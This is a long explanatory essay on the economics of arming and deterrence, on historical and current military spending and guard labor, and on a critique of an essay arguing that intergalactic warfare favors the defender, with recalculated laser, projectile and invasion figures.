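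Coe (2012) argues in the dissertation *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that the cost of keeping peace has already led to a war on Earth. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, troops stationed nearby, no-fly zones and weapons inspections. In Coe's account, these measures could have kept Iraq from building nuclear weapons, but continuing them came to look more costly than a war, and the United States invaded in 2003. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued before the invasion that the United States could instead let Iraq's nuclear program continue and deter Iraq afterwards. Coe has to assume that American leaders thought this worse than war. The model was also built to fit this one conflict, so it shows that costly peace could explain the war, but not how common such wars are.

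Coe concludes that if peace is costly enough, a war can leave both sides better off on average, and outsiders who prevent it by making war more destructive may do harm. In the example above, raising the destruction from 10% to 25% would keep the peace, but each power would have 80% instead of 90%. Coe grants that the powers would do better still if they could trust each other to disarm. Costly peace therefore depends on the same commitment problems and hidden information that cause other wars, and these can be very expensive for both sides even if no war breaks out.

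What a power gains by winning a war also depends on how it would treat the people it conquered. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) assumes that the citizens of a democracy would give the people of any conquered territory the same rights they have themselves. In the model, two democracies never fight, but a pair that includes an autocracy sometimes does, when fighting is cheaper than deterrence. A power that would treat the people it conquered as equals has little to gain by conquest, so its neighbors need fewer arms to feel safe from it.

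### How much arming does deterrence require?

Arms can deter a rival, but paying for them makes peace less attractive to the power that buys them. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes the resulting feedback loop. If A arms to protect itself, A has less to lose by attacking, so B needs more arms to deter A, and buying them makes B more tempted to attack.

A much simpler example than Fearon's model shows how strong the loop can be. Take two equal powers, each with output of 1, and let *t* be 1. A war would destroy 40% of everything, and the winner would take the rest, worth 1.2, and disarm. If A spends 10% of its output on arms, it keeps 0.9 in peace, so it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 75% (0.9/1.2). B can prevent that with arms worth 3.3% of output. If A spends 30%, it keeps only 0.7 in peace, so it attacks if its chance of winning is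 above 58%, and B needs to spend 21% to prevent that. Tripling A's arms raises the amount B needs more than sixfold.

Two powers that arm equally could keep the peace at any level of arms up to 40% of output, so they might as well agree on a very low one. But a small secret buildup can overwhelm a small arsenal. Suppose either power could secretly add arms worth 5% of its output before the other noticed, and the buildup was too brief for its cost to matter. Each would then be safe from attack only if both held arms worth between about 1.4% and 36% of output. Below that range a secret buildup would bring almost certain victory, and above it peace would be too expensive to be worth keeping. If either could hide a buildup worth 20% of its output, the safe range would shrink to between 10% and 20%, and at 25% no level of arms would keep the peace.

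Fearon uses the term "war constraint" for the limit on how far states can cooperate to keep arms low. In the example, permanent peacetime spending on arms depends mainly on how much a rival could build in secret. Powers that could inspect each other well might need to spend very little, even if neither trusted the other.

It is uncertain whether arms prevent wars. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro compared defense budgets and armed conflicts in many countries over 75 years. Increases in spending did not change the risk of conflict in the short run, but led to a small, lasting decline later. Wars killed more soldiers when spending was higher. These results are roughly what one would expect if rivals match each other's purchases, because equal increases make a war more destructive without changing the odds of victory. They don't support the idea that very heavy spending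 would make space much safer.

### Does more spending favor the defender?

In the ratio formula, doubling both arsenals leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In these models, extra investment by both sides does shift the balance, helping the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high.

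The reason is easiest to see with software. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not found and repaired. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with the same probability. If that probability is 10%, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable flaws (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). At 50% it can expect 25, at 90% it is back to 9, and at 100% it has none, because the defender has found them all too. An article by the same authors in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, points out that the early effect of a new technology can therefore be the reverse of its later one. Something similar can happen on a border. An attacker can go around a few troops, but once there are enough to cover the whole line, extra attackers can no longer find a gap.

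*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, they do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy spending and the wars that still break out are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small, so the states do somewhat better than when the advantage is moderate. A technology that helps defenders a little could therefore leave everyone worse off if it replaced quick wars with heavy arming.

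For powers with whole galaxies at their disposal, high investment should favor defense if the number of things to guard stays fixed while budgets grow. The defender could cover every weak point, and the share of its resources spent on defense would fall toward zero as it grew richer. But a power that settled more of space would also have more to guard. If it could stop attackers at its frontier, a territory with 1,000 times the volume would have only 100 times the surface, so the share spent on defense could fall by nine tenths. If attackers could slip past the frontier and strike any star, the power would have to guard every star, and the share would not fall at all.

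## What share of output have past societies spent on fighting and guarding?

In the contest models, the share of resources spent on arms can be anywhere from under 1% to 90%. Real states at peace have mostly spent between 1% and 10% of their output on their armed forces, while great powers in a total war have spent from 40% to about 75% for a few years. Adding police, courts and private guards to military spending nearly doubles the share of output spent today.

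### Military budgets today

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiles the most widely used figures. SIPRI (2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person. This was 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009. The United States spent 3.1% of its output, China an estimated 1.7%, Russia 7.5% and Algeria 8.8%. Ukraine, fighting for its survival, spent 40%.

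The share will probably rise. In June 2025 the members of NATO, the 32-state military alliance, raised their spending target from 2% of output to 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% of output must go to core military spending, and the rest can cover related needs such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. Only Poland and Latvia spent more than 3.5% in 2025. American military spending fell by 7.5% that year, mainly because the government cut financial military aid to other countries. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on military spending, expects the fall to be short-lived. He told NE Herald (*Operation Sindoor boost*) that Congress had approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

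SIPRI works from open sources, so its figures depend on what governments publish. Russia now classifies about 79% of its national defense budget, and Iran pays for part of its missile and drone programs outside its official budget. SIPRI's world total leaves out North Korea. Estimates differ even for Canada, where NATO's figure is $5 billion higher than SIPRI's $37.5 billion. NATO's new category for defense-related spending, set at 1.5% of GDP, will make measurement harder because it gives governments a reason to relabel civilian projects, as Italy reportedly tried to do with a bridge to Sicily.

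Wartime figures are the least certain. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) puts Ukraine's military spending at 21% of output, about half of SIPRI's figure for the same year.

### The longer record

Nobody measured national output in the ancient world, so historians have to make educated guesses about the size of the economy as well as the cost of the army. Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen put the output of the Roman Empire in the second century at close to 20 billion sesterces a year. Estimates of the army's cost mostly fall between 400 and 700 million, or about 2% to 3.5% of output.

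Much better accounts survive from eighteenth-century Britain. The historian John Brewer found that between 75% and 85% of government spending went to the army and navy or to debts from earlier wars. Patrick O'Brien estimates that taxes took about 12% of national income in the 1780s, so the military and war debts took roughly a tenth of national income. The armed forces used less than that, because interest on old debt moves money from taxpayers to lenders without using up labor or materials.

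Estimates for the main European powers at the height of the First World War run from about a third of output to more than half, though some include civilian government spending. The Second World War is better documented. In the economic historian Mark Harrison's comparison, military spending peaked at more than 40% of national income in the United States, about 55% in Britain, 60% in the Soviet Union, 70% in Germany and 75% in Japan. Britain and the Soviet Union could spend so much partly because American supplies met some of their needs. Ukraine also relies on foreign support today. In 2025 it received $52.2 billion from its partners for its state budget, equal to about five eighths of its military spending.

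US military spending reached its Cold War peak of about 14% of output in 1953, during the Korean War. It was about 9% at the height of the Vietnam War and 6% in the mid-1980s, according to the US government's budget tables. The Soviet share is much less certain. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate from between 6% and 8% to between 11% and 13%, mainly because it concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought, so the same arsenal took far more of the economy to build. Later CIA estimates for the 1980s were around 15% to 17%.

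Military spending fell after the Soviet Union collapsed. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026), a blog post that reproduces SIPRI's series since 1988, shows the drop in the early 1990s and the later rise in Asia and Europe. By 2000 the United States was spending about 3% of its output on defense. Measured in constant dollars, though, the world now spends more than in any year SIPRI has recorded. In 2024 a commission appointed by Congress suggested returning the Pentagon's budget to its Cold War share of output. Stimson Center's *The Ugly Truth about the Permanent War Economy* (2024) estimates that this would cost $5 trillion to $10 trillion over a decade, on top of the $9.3 trillion already planned. It also criticizes people who want a bigger arms industry for rarely saying how or when the country would shrink it again.

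### The total cost of violence

The Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank that ranks countries by how peaceful they are, estimates that violence cost the world $21.8 trillion in 2025, or 10.5% of output. This is about four times the share spent on militaries. The table groups the institute's 18 categories into six.

| Billions of dollars, 2025 | Direct | Indirect | Multiplier | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
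| Armed forces | 4,726 | 0 | 4,726 | 9,452 |
| Police, courts and other internal security | 3,175 | 0 | 3,175 | 6,351 |
| Private security | 758 | 0 | 758 | 1,516 |
| Crime, suicide, prison and fear | 231 | 2,392 | 231 | 2,853 |
| Damage from armed conflict | 42 | 751 | 42 | 836 |
| Veterans, peace operations and refugee agency | 399 | 0 | 399 | 798 |

The multiplier column accounts for most of the gap. The institute assumes that every dollar of direct cost, if saved, would have created another dollar of economic activity, so it counts each dollar twice. This is hard to defend for armies, because soldiers spend their pay in shops too. The extra activity lost is at most the difference between what military and civilian spending would have stimulated. The multiplier also doesn't apply to a civilization with a fixed stock of resources, because taking one star out of military use doesn't create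 a second one.

The institute also converts currencies by what they buy at home, which raises the dollar cost of soldiers in countries where wages and prices are low. This is why its figure for direct military spending is $4.7 trillion while SIPRI's is $2.9 trillion. But the same conversion raises measured world output, and the institute's figure is about 2.3% of output, close to SIPRI's 2.5%.

Armed forces, police, courts and private guards together cost $8.7 trillion directly, or about 4.2% of world output. This is the closest estimate of the whole world's defensive overhead that the institute's data allow, but it includes much ordinary policing that would be needed even if states never threatened each other.

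Damage from armed conflict comes to 0.4% of output, so by this count the world spends nearly six times as much on armies as it loses to war. The real gap is smaller, because the institute counts $960 billion in indirect costs for homicides, including victims' lost earnings, but none for people killed in war. 2025 is also a poor guide to a typical century, because one war between great powers can destroy more than decades of smaller wars.

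The headline share also depends on the method. Vision of Humanity's *What is the economic impact of violence in 2025* summarizes an earlier edition, which gave $19.97 trillion, or 11.6% of output, for 2024. Together, the two editions imply that world output grew by a fifth in one year, which it did not.

### Guard labor

Government spending figures leave out people who guard things for private employers. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev tried to include them by counting guard labor, meaning work that protects property and enforces claims instead of producing goods. Their broad measure covers workplace supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, soldiers, civilian defense employees and the workers who make military equipment. It also covers prisoners and the unemployed, who do no guarding, because in their model the fear of prison keeps people from stealing and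 the fear of unemployment keeps employees working.

The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, reported in 2014 that guard labor's share of the American labor force had risen fivefold since 1890, by Bowles and Jayadev's count. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, defined guard labor by occupations that get work out of other people and found that its share rose from 19.5% of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Soldiers and defense workers did not cause this rise. In Bowles and Jayadev's figures, the military part fell from 5.4% of the labor force in 1966 to 1.5% in 2002.

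Among rich countries around 2000, guard labor ranged from a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in the United States and Britain, not counting police and private guards, for which comparable data were lacking. Supervisors made up 4.4% in Sweden and about three times as much in the United States. Spain and Greece ranked high mainly because the measure includes the unemployed, and many people there were out of work. Bowles and Jayadev found that countries with more unequal incomes had more guard labor. In a narrower chart of theirs, which The Society Pages reproduced, the United States ranked first among 16 countries for both inequality and protective service workers.

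The measure depends most on whether it includes supervisors, who are its largest part in the United States. Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that foremen also solve technical problems, which is productive work. In a 1980 survey, 19.7% of American workers said they directed the tasks of more than one subordinate, but only 10.6% could also reward or punish them. The total can therefore shift by nine percentage points of the labor force depending on who counts as a supervisor. Counting the unemployed is even more doubtful, since many people lose their jobs because demand has fallen, and calling them part of a system of guarding assumes that the model is right.

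The narrow measure also has problems. Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people* pointed out that "protective services" includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and that private guards are only about a third of it. In *The Demand for ‘Guard Labour’* (2017), Geloso and Kufenko questioned whether inequality explains the numbers at all. Geloso's summary in RealClearPolicy, *A Hidden Cost of the War on Drugs* (2017), offers drug prohibition as another explanation.

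A measure of the burden that rivals impose on one another should leave out supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, because a state with no enemies would still have them. Quartz reported that 5.2 million Americans worked as guards, served in the armed forces or made weapons in 2011, about 3.4% of a labor force of some 154 million.

### What drives the share?

Rivalry is the clearest influence on military spending. Algeria and Morocco spend heavily because of their long dispute over Western Sahara. Japan's military spending has reached 1.4% of output, its highest share since 1958, because of fears about China and North Korea. Taiwan has pledged to aim for 5% by 2030. European spending doubled between 2016 and 2025, mainly because of Russia's war against Ukraine.

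Wealth alone doesn't seem to raise the share. China's military spending grew by 62% over the same decade but stayed at about 1.7% of output because the economy grew as well. The American share fell by more than three quarters between 1953 and 2000 while the country became much richer. This counts against the version of the contest model in which powers put all additional wealth into arms once they are rich enough.

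A government also has to collect the money. Armed forces take 6.9% of government spending worldwide, which implies that governments now handle more than a third of world output. Rome handled perhaps a twentieth, so an army that cost 3% of output used up most of its budget. Modern states have far more room to increase military spending. Russia now puts 20% of government spending into its military, and Ukraine puts in 63%. Some governments find the money without raising taxes. Britain has cut foreign aid, and Germany has exempted military spending above 1% of output from its borrowing limit.

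The need to keep people alive sets a firmer limit on war spending than taxation does. If a farming society produces a quarter more than its people need to survive, it can spend at most a fifth of its output on war. A society that produces ten times what its people need could spend 90%. But societies that could spend a larger share don't always do so. In Harrison's comparison of five countries, the United States was the richest but had the lowest peak share. The much poorer Soviet Union and Japan had higher peaks, and many of their civilians went hungry or starved.

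Military budgets give little sign that nuclear weapons have made security cheaper, even though a few survivable missiles can deter a much larger army. SIPRI's figures cover eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel, which does not officially acknowledge its arsenal. These states spend an average of 3.7% of output on their militaries, compared with 2.5% for the world. That may only mean that states in dangerous rivalries are the ones that build the bomb. The weapons were also expensive. *Atomic Audit*, a study published by the Brookings Institution, found that nuclear weapons and related programs took about 29% of American military spending from 1940 to 1996. The United States kept large conventional forces throughout, partly because a threat to destroy the world is not a believable answer to a small attack.

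### Do rivals spend less after they unite?

If two rivals merge, they no longer have to arm against each other, so military spending should fall. The evidence is thin and hard to interpret. Germany reunited in 1990, and its military spending did not exceed 2% of output again until 2025. But the Soviet threat disappeared at the same time, and spending fell across much of the world, including in countries that had not merged with another.

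Just before the First World War, most of Europe's great powers spent roughly 3% to 5% of output on their armed forces. The United States, which covered a comparable area under one government, spent less than 1%. This suggests that Europe might have saved most of that money if it had been one state. But oceans also protected the United States, and having one government had not prevented a civil war that killed well over half a million people.

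Rivals can stop arming against each other without merging, as France and Germany did. Scientific American cites them as two nations between which war has become inconceivable. Yet France spent 2.0% of output on its armed forces in 2025 and Germany 2.3%, because both now worry about Russia. The savings from union or friendship last only if no outside rival remains.

States also keep spending on internal guarding after their borders are safe. The world spends $3.2 trillion directly on police, courts and other internal security, two thirds of what it spends on armies. In the United States, the share of the labor force in private guarding, policing and prisons grew after 1948, and nearly half of the guards had private employers by 2002. So a peaceful union would remove only part of the spending on fighting and guarding, and the rest could be large.

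### What carries over to space?

If spacefaring societies permanently spent today's 4.2% share on soldiers, police and guards, they would use up the equivalent of about 800 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. That would be a real loss, but a small one compared with the 50% or more that goes to arms in the simplest contest models. History gives some reason to hope for a share of about this size, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of conditions, some of which would not hold in space.

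In an economy run by machines, the need to feed people would limit military spending much less. The machines would need power, repair and replacement, but that might take only a tiny fraction of output. If it took 1%, the other 99% could go into weapons. This alone wouldn't make heavy spending likely. Today's rich countries could devote half of their output to arms, as several poorer countries did in the 1940s, but they spend 2% or 3%. Rome spent about the same share, though it could have spared far less. In peacetime, states have spent according to the threats they perceive, and much less than they could have.

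A higher limit on military spending would matter more in a long emergency. States kept up the efforts of the world wars for only a few years, by borrowing, letting houses and factories wear out, and asking exhausted people to go without. Machines wouldn't tire, and a machine economy might not have to let anyone go hungry, so two rivals could each spend 70% of their output on war until one gave way. While there was still empty space to settle, a power that did this would fall behind rivals that built settler ships instead. That pressure to spend less on war would end once every reachable galaxy had an owner.

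Military budgets on Earth also measure something slightly different from what a space power would care about. SIPRI's figures include salaries and soldiers' pensions, and a country with a large army mainly gives up the work its soldiers could have done elsewhere. A power with abundant machine labor would instead be short of matter and energy. A dormant missile uses almost no energy, so guarding a galaxy could take far less than 4% of its matter and energy. It could also take far more if attackers can strike from a great distance with little warning and the defender has to keep shields or interceptors running around every star.

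## Could one galaxy attack another at an affordable cost?

How much a power has to spend on shields and interceptors depends on what an enemy could send at it, how early it could detect the attack, and how much energy it would need to stop it. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) examines these questions for a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. It assumes that each galaxy is home to a galaxy-scale civilization, and that the two have about the same resources and every technology that known physics allows.

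Millidge, an AI researcher, concludes that war between galaxies fairly strongly favors the defender. An attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and probably more than it could gain. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily have details wrong. Several of his figures are wrong, and some corrections help the attacker while others help the defender.

### Lasers

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. The collectors could power a phased array, a field of lasers that fire in step and act like one huge lens. Peaceful civilizations would want such arrays to send power around their own galaxy, so building them would not reveal a plan to attack. Millidge supposes that the attacker could focus 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius. That is about 1/400 of the Milky Way's output, by Ord's figure.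 The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam.

Breaking up the Earth takes about 10³² joules, which this beam would deliver in a millisecond. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, an error that makes no practical difference. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, repeated it in a 2026 video about the essay.

The width of the beam is a bigger problem. Light spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

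1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture,

where the aperture is the width of the array. *A Proposed Method for a Photon-Counting Laser Coherence Detection System* (2019) uses the same rule and puts 84% of the beam's power inside that spot. Millidge writes of apertures thousands of kilometers across. But at 2.5 million light-years, an array 1,000 km wide that used infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometer would make a spot with a radius of 29 million km. A 300 km spot needs an array about 96 million km wide, or 0.64 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lubin (2016), in *The Search for Directed Intelligence*, uses a slightly different formula for square arrays, which gives about 0.5.

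A figure in the essay leads to nearly the same answer. Millidge estimates that a telescope array would have to be 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance to pick out details 1 km across in Andromeda. The same optics apply to lasers, so focusing a beam to a 300 km spot there would take an array about a third as wide as the Earth–Sun distance.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous web page that lists nine objections to the essay, treats this as the essay's worst mistake. The page gives the required aperture as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters in one place and as 100 to 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance in another. These ranges barely overlap, and both are over a hundred times too large.

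The civilizations Millidge has in mind could build an array of the right size. Lubin ranks civilizations by the laser arrays they can build, and an array 100 million km wide would put its builders in his class 11, which can turn the power of a star like the Sun into a beam. A solid disc that wide would have about a fortieth of the area of a Dyson sphere built at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

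Even the small arrays would be deadly. A beam of 10³⁵ watts, spread over a spot 29 million km in radius, would still be about 27 billion times as strong as sunlight at the Earth and would break up the planet in six or seven hours.

### Aiming at where something was

An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it has to predict where its target will be 5 million years after the moment it observes. Millidge thinks stars, planets and the black hole at the galaxy's center move predictably enough for an attacker to hit them, along with any Dyson spheres.

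An attack on another galaxy would need extremely precise aim. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025) notes that even beams sent within one galaxy need precise pointing, detailed knowledge of how stars move, and a correction for how gravity bends light. Over 5 million years, an error of 2 nanometers per second in the target's estimated speed grows to 300 km. Observers who could locate a star to within 1 km would have to track it for about 17,000 years to measure its speed that precisely. The attacker in Millidge's scenario spends millions of years mapping its target, so this precision looks possible as long as nothing disturbs the target.

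A defender can easily make the attacker's beam miss. A 300 km beam will miss a habitat that changes its speed by more than 2 nanometers per second after the light that the attacker sees has left. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) recommends that ships take unpredictable courses for the same reason. Millidge suggests that the defender take its stars apart, store the hydrogen, and live in billions upon billions of moving habitats that burn it in fusion reactors. He says attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." Living this way wastes some energy and slows communication.

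The attacker could instead sweep its beam across the whole galaxy. Millidge says this would greatly increase the energy needed, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Suppose the beam destroys a habitat by delivering 3 billion joules to each square meter facing it, enough to boil away a meter of ice. The figures that follow are original estimates. Sweeping a Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit would take 2×10³² joules. Sweeping one around each of 100 billion stars would take about six days of a galaxy's output. If the habitats could be anywhere in a disc 100,000 light-years across, the attacker would have to sweep the whole disc, which would take 1.7 million years of output.

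Dispersal therefore multiplies the energy needed for the attack by about 100 million, to 1.7 million years of stellar output. The attack would still be possible, because stars will shine for many billions of years and a determined attacker could spare that much. Shielding every habitat with ten meters of ice would raise the requirement to 17 million years of output, though the defender would have to find the matter. Habitats that drifted out of the beam's way during the long sweep would survive.

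A target that cannot move needs much heavier protection than one that can. Millidge thinks shielding fixed infrastructure against a long strike could take several stars' worth of matter, plus a cooling system larger than Earth's orbit. He also suggests hiding valuable things behind a black hole, which would swallow a beam or bend it past them.

Hiding behind a black hole is unsafe, because it blocks only beams aimed straight at it, and its gravity can bend and focus other beams onto the target. *Gravitational lensing for interstellar power transmission* (2023) considers sending power from star to star by using their gravity as lenses, and Turyshev (2024), in *Search for gravitationally lensed interstellar transmissions*, concludes that this is feasible. Suppose a habitat is hidden behind the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, 100 times as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun.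 By the standard formula for the bending of light, a beam that passed the black hole at about four times the Earth–Sun distance would curve around and hit the habitat.

Earth is now an almost ideal target for a laser because it follows a predictable path and everyone lives on it. Millidge notes that life on Earth has been visible from other galaxies for hundreds of millions of years, and takes our survival as some evidence that no hostile galaxy-scale civilization is nearby. Wiblin infers that an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely.

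### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile travels at a large fraction of the speed of light and destroys its target by impact. It can carry sensors and small thrusters, so it can look for targets and steer toward them as it approaches. Millidge considers it the right weapon against moving habitats. The attacker could aim at a general region and leave the choice of targets to the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight.

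Each kilogram moving at 90% of the speed of light carries 1.2×10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 28-megaton bomb releases, according to the formula in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015). The attacker needs at least that much energy to launch it.

Light from the launch also arrives before the projectile, so a defender who sees it gets a warning. Millidge and Wiblin put the warning at 250,000 years for a projectile at 90% of light speed, but the figure is closer to 280,000. The warning is much shorter at higher speeds.

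| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Warning if seen at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.2×10¹⁷ | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 5.5×10¹⁷ | 25,000 years |
| 99.99% | 6.3×10¹⁸ | 250 years |

Cutting the warning by a factor of 1,100 takes only about 50 times as much energy, but matter in the way limits how fast a projectile can safely go. A gram of dust that hits a projectile at 90% of light speed releases as much energy as 28,000 tons of TNT. Yurtsever and Wilkinson put the safe speed within a galaxy well below that, though they assume that advanced civilizations will find ways to cope with dust and larger debris. They also calculate that a fast object would scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills space, which might make it visible from far away.

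Millidge suggests that defenders could spread thin clouds of dust along likely approaches, to damage projectiles and make them glow. Attackers might be able to clear a path. *Lasers* (2012), on the space blog Centauri Dreams, describes proposals for protecting starships, including a laser or particle beam that would push debris aside and a cloud of dust that would fly ahead of the ship and vaporize larger grains. But a projectile that fired a laser ahead of itself would be easier to see.

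If the defender misses the launch, it has much less time to respond. For a projectile moving at 90% of light speed, the warning time is a ninth of the time its light took to reach the defender. A projectile first seen 90 light-years away arrives 10 years later, and one first seen at 100 times the Earth-Sun distance arrives an hour and a half later. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on interstellar deterrence, found that a civilization confined to its planet might get only 12 to 24 hours of warning.

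Much therefore depends on whether the attacker can hide the launch. In Millidge's ideal first strike, the projectiles and lasers arrive together. At 90% of light speed, the projectiles would have to leave about 280,000 years before the lasers fire, so a defender that spotted the launch would have that long to scatter before either weapon arrived. Millidge thinks the attacker could partly hide the launch among its ordinary industry. Once the projectiles are between galaxies, where little else is that large or that fast, he thinks watchers would probably have the advantage.

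### How cheap is it to push a projectile aside?

The defender only has to push the projectile slightly off course, not absorb its energy, because a deflected projectile will almost certainly fly through the galaxy without hitting anything. Light that bounces off an object gives it momentum equal to twice the light's energy divided by the speed of light, according to Yurtsever and Wilkinson's formula for reflected photons.

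A million-ton projectile moving at 90% of light speed takes 4,000 seconds to travel one light-hour. To make it miss by 100 km, a defender who pushes it at that distance has to give it a sideways speed of 25 meters per second. Doing this by reflecting light off the projectile takes about 9×10¹⁸ joules, one 13-millionth of the projectile's kinetic energy. Pushing it a year earlier would reduce the energy needed by a factor of 8,000.

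The anonymous critic of the essay estimates that the defender would need about 10²⁰ joules against the same projectile, and says that this is no mere flick. But it is still only about a millionth of the energy the attacker used.

Steering the projectile reduces this advantage. A projectile at 90% of light speed follows close behind its own light, so a defender sees it late. If a laser near the target hits the projectile a light-hour away, the latest sighting it could have used for aiming is 20 hours old by then. A sideways change of 10 meters per second right after that sighting would put the projectile 720 km from where the defender expected it. If the beam were wide enough to cover every position within that distance, only about two billionths of its light would hit the projectile, and pushing the projectile would take 40 times as much energy as it carries.

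The defender can get around this by placing lasers along the approach. A station one light-second from the projectile's path can aim from a sighting only about 10 seconds old. The table shows original estimates for projectiles intercepted one light-hour from their target. They assume that the defender reflects light off the larger projectile and boils away the smaller one, so that its vapor spreads over thousands of kilometers and becomes too thin to break a hull.

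| Projectile | Position of the laser | Energy of the beam (joules) | Projectile's energy compared with the beam's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A million tons, cannot steer | Near the target | 9×10¹⁸ | 13 million times as much |
| A million tons, can steer | Near the target | 5×10²⁷ | A fortieth as much |
| A million tons, can steer | One light-second from the path | 10²⁰ | A million times as much |
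| 1 kg, can steer | One light-second from the path | 9×10¹³ | 1,300 times as much |

Boiling off part of the projectile's surface, as Millidge proposes, pushes it thousands of times harder than reflected light does for the same energy, so a laser near the target might also give the defender an advantage of tens or hundreds to one. But a projectile with a lot of fuel left could correct its course after the push. The defender would then have to push harder or destroy the projectile's sensors, which Millidge thinks lasers could do easily because sensors have to be on the outside.

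The table leaves out the resources needed for the stations. A projectile could come from any part of Andromeda, so at one light-hour from a habitat its possible paths cover an area a few light-minutes wide. Keeping a station within one light-second of every path would take roughly 10,000 stations per habitat. If the stations were ten times as far apart, about 100 would be enough, and deflecting the million-ton projectile would still take only a ten-thousandth of its energy.

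### Decoys and mass attacks

Millidge expects an attacker to launch trillions or quintillions of projectiles, along with decoys and jamming devices. Larger carriers would break up near the target into swarms of small warheads, each weaving at random. Waves would arrive together to overwhelm the defending lasers.

A kilogram of decoy takes as much energy to launch as a kilogram of warhead. Very light decoys take little energy, but a laser pulse pushes a light object further than a heavy one, so the defender can tell them apart if it has time. Splitting the projectiles works better than adding decoys. By the estimates above, breaking a million-ton projectile into kilogram pieces cuts the defender's advantage from a million to one to about a thousand to one. A 1 kg piece would still hit with the energy of a very large hydrogen bomb, but it is less clear whether so small an object could carry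 the sensors and engines it needs.

The launch energy would hardly deter a galaxy-scale civilization. Launching a quintillion 1 kg projectiles at 90% of light speed would take about three thousandths of a second of the Milky Way's energy output. A year's output could launch 10²⁸ kg, the mass of about 1,800 Earths. If the defender kept a 1,000-to-one energy advantage, it could stop all of that with about nine hours of its own output. Millidge's claim that an attack would use more resources than it could gain therefore depends on the defender keeping its advantage against a mass attack, not on the energy needed to cross the distance.

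The defender also needs enough lasers and sensors in the right places at the right moment, and some have to survive the first strike. Millidge suggests that it build overlapping defenses, keep cold and dark reserves on obscure orbits, and hold back weapons for a counterattack. He thinks one well-placed laser installation could deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second. He gives no calculation for this, and neither he nor his critics have simulated such a battle.

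Distance handicaps the attacker here too, because it would not see the result of its first laser strike until 5 million years after firing. Until then, it could only keep firing blind or stop.

### Invasion ships

An attacker can destroy a civilization with lasers and projectiles, but to take its territory the attacker has to send ships that stop when they arrive. Lasers at home can push a ship up to speed, but the attacker has nobody at the destination to slow it down, so if the ship brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel.

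Wiblin describes braking as requiring roughly as much fuel again, but fast ships need far more. With a good fusion engine, whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship braking from 90% of light speed would have to set off with 2.5 million tons for every ton it delivers. At a tenth of light speed, the figure drops to 2.7 tons, but the journey takes 25 million years.

These ratios would rule out sending a large fleet at high speed, but not a small group of self-replicating probes. Millidge expects invaders to be probes of this kind, which would land in damaged regions and build copies of themselves from the wreckage. Sending 1,000 tons of them at 90% of light speed, including fuel, would take about 3×10²⁹ joules, less than a microsecond of a galaxy's output.

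The anonymous critic points out that a ship may not need fuel to brake, because a magnetic sail could slow it by dragging against the thin gas in space. Millidge had already considered this, and answers that the drag would produce light in all directions and give the ship away. He calls a braking ship a "gigantic beacon", which describes a fleet better than a small probe. A 1,000-ton probe that shed its speed over 1,000 years would give off about 4 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about a hundred trillion times as much. Defenders who kept watch with very large telescopes could probably find the probe, but careless ones might miss it.

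After landing, the probe would face a defender with all its industry nearby, able to bring in supplies within decades or centuries. Help from the probe's home would take millions of years to arrive. But if the probe survived long enough to build lasers, it could aim them using information that was centuries or millennia old, rather than millions of years old. In Millidge's account, the defender therefore has to track every sizable use of matter and energy in its own galaxy, even under bombardment. He and Wiblin both think invasion makes sense only late in a war, after other weapons have wrecked the defenses.

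### Equal sides and known physics

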